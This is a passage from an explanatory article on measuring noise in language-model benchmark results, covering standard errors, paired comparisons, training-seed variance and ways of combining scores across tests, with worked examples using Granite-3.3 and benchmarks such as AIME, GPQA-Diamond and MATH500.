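| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80% | 1.1 | ±2 |

Granite-3.3's gain of 6.6 points on GPQA-Diamond could well be chance, because its standard error is about 4.4 points with one attempt per question. The standard error of a gain is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, assuming the scores are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply such long-established methods to language models.

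Even these error bars may be too narrow for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual method tends to understate uncertainty badly on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model solves none of 30 problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that solves 9% of such problems would still fail all 30 about 6% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian and other methods that handle such cases, and they provide free software for them.

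### What repeated attempts remove

Repeated attempts remove the luck in individual answers but not the luck in which questions are on the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving question $i$ and the model tries each question $K$ times, the squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right)$$

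A hypothetical model solves 6 of the 30 AIME questions 90% of the time, 12 of them 30% of the time and the other 12 never, so its expected score is 30%. The first term in the brackets is 0.108, and the second is 0.102 for a single attempt. One attempt per question gives the same standard error as before, 8.4 points. With 64 attempts per question, it falls to 6.0 points. Reducing it much further would require more questions, because additional attempts make almost no difference.

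Developers usually want to know how a model would do on contests other than last year's AIME, so they have to include both terms, although the first can be ignored by someone who cares only about these 30 questions.

The formula also means that on 30 questions, sampling alone can produce a standard deviation between runs of at most 9.1 points, when every $p_i$ is 50%. Hochlehnert and colleagues give a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, so the upper end is too high and is more likely the gap between the best and worst runs. Their warning still holds, because when they retested several 1.5-billion-weight models that other teams had trained further, the gains on AIME 2024 fell within the range of scores that the starting model produced by chance.

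### Comparing answers question by question

Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. A paired test uses this by counting only the questions on which they differ. If the new model newly solves $b$ questions and newly fails $c$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Granite-3.3's 6.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to 13 questions. If the model solved 28 questions it had previously missed and missed 15 it had previously solved, the standard error would be 3.3 points, and the gain would just reach the usual threshold of about two standard errors. If those numbers were 48 and 35, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and the same gain would fall short. Telling these cases apart requires the individual answers, not just the published scores.

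For two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval, Wang finds that an ordinary comparison can detect a difference as small as 11 points. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. In another example, an ordinary comparison on SWE-bench Verified couldn't separate the models from two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and after averaging over five successive checkpoints it was 3.5.

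Pairing requires no extra testing if the same team tests both models, but it does require both models' answers to each question, which few papers publish. It also helps less on multiple-choice tests when the models are close to guessing, because their lucky guesses don't fall on the same questions. With enough attempts, even a consistent one-point difference becomes statistically significant, so developers still have to decide how large a gain matters.

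### Luck in training

These error bars apply to finished models. A paired test can show that one checkpoint beats another without showing that its training data was better, because the same data in a different order would have produced a different model. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences between them were more common than chance would explain on one question-answering test, and less common on HellaSwag.

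The direct remedy is to train each model several times. For a comparison like IBM's, five runs of each of two data mixes would take 270 billion tokens, instead of 54 billion for one run of each. To find a method that needs less compute, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion weights, half with different starting weights and half with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Developers can therefore test several late checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are unstable. This doesn't replace a second run, because the same random choices, such as data order, affect all the checkpoints from a run.

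### The case for a single number

A developer with ten candidate mixes can release only one model, so they have to weigh math, code and logic against each other. If they don't use an average, the weights are still there but implicit. Looking at every test separately also raises the risk of mistaking noise for a real difference. With six independent tests and a 5% risk of such a false alarm on each, the risk of at least one is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%.

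Averages can also reduce noise. Suppose a mix improves each of six tests by 3 points, and each difference has a standard error of 3 points. No single result is convincing, but the average of the six has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{6}$, or 1.2 points, so the 3-point gain is about 2.4 standard errors. Heineman and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used small models to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion weights. Their predictions were off by 39% for GSM8K and 12% for MATH, but by only 2.3% for the average of 30 tests.

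Averaging scores works best when the tests are about equally precise and the data affects them in the same direction. After continued pretraining, Granite-3.3's MATH500 score has a standard error of 1.8 points with one attempt per question. Averaging it with scores on two AIME papers raises the error to 4.0 points, because the 60 AIME questions together get twice the weight of the 500 MATH500 questions. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of luck in training, which can raise or lower all the math scores together.

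### Other ways to combine tests

Averaging each model's rank across the tests avoids the problem of units, but it ignores how large the differences between models are. The table ranks Granite-3.3 and the three mixes that Runwal and colleagues tried on it.

| Mix | Code | Math | GPQA-Diamond | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4th | 4th | 2nd | 3.3 |
| Math | 3rd | 3rd | 4th | 3.3 |
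| Math and code | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 2.0 |
| Math, code and science | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 1.3 |

The math mix scored 27 points higher than the untouched model in math, yet the two tie on average rank. The math mix ranks one place higher in both math and code, but two places lower on GPQA-Diamond, where both models scored below chance. If the math-and-code mix is left out of the ranking, the math mix comes out ahead (2.3 to 2.7), although neither model's scores change.

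A win rate, the share of tests or domains on which one model beats another, doesn't depend on which other models are in the table. It would have revealed one of the hidden losses in Akter and colleagues' results, since the reasoning group with the mixed SFT set beat the baseline in only one of four domains. But with the diverse set, each won two domains, because a 0.4-point lead in code counts as much as a 10.5-point loss in math.

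Wang recommends dividing each difference by its standard error, which gives a z-score, and looking at the list before combining it. With equal weights, the combined score for $m$ tests is the sum of the z-scores divided by $\sqrt{m}$. For the two Llama-3.1 models that differed in science data, the approximate z-scores, assuming one attempt per question and no pairing, are +2.4 on GPQA-Diamond, −0.5 and −0.1 on the two AIME papers, and −0.7 on MATH500. Together they give

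$$\frac{2.4 - 0.5 - 0.1 - 0.7}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.6$$

The list supports a gain in science and leaves the loss in math uncertain, while the combined score does not support a general improvement. However, a z-score measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the gain, so a tiny improvement on a huge test can have a higher z-score than a large improvement on a small test.

Developers can also drop noisy tests. Heineman and colleagues kept the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the most signal relative to noise, and small models' scores then predicted the ranking of larger models slightly better (by 2.6 points). Half of the 20 subjects with many labeling errors were among the 20 noisiest. But the remaining subjects may no longer represent what the full test was meant to cover, and a team that drops tests after seeing its results can easily drop the unfavorable ones.

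Fixing the weights before training prevents that and takes no extra compute. The weights should reflect what the model is for, so a coding assistant and a math tutor need different ones. Publishing the domain scores beside the average lets readers apply their own weights and find the weight at which the ranking reverses, such as 20% for instruction following in Akter and colleagues' table.
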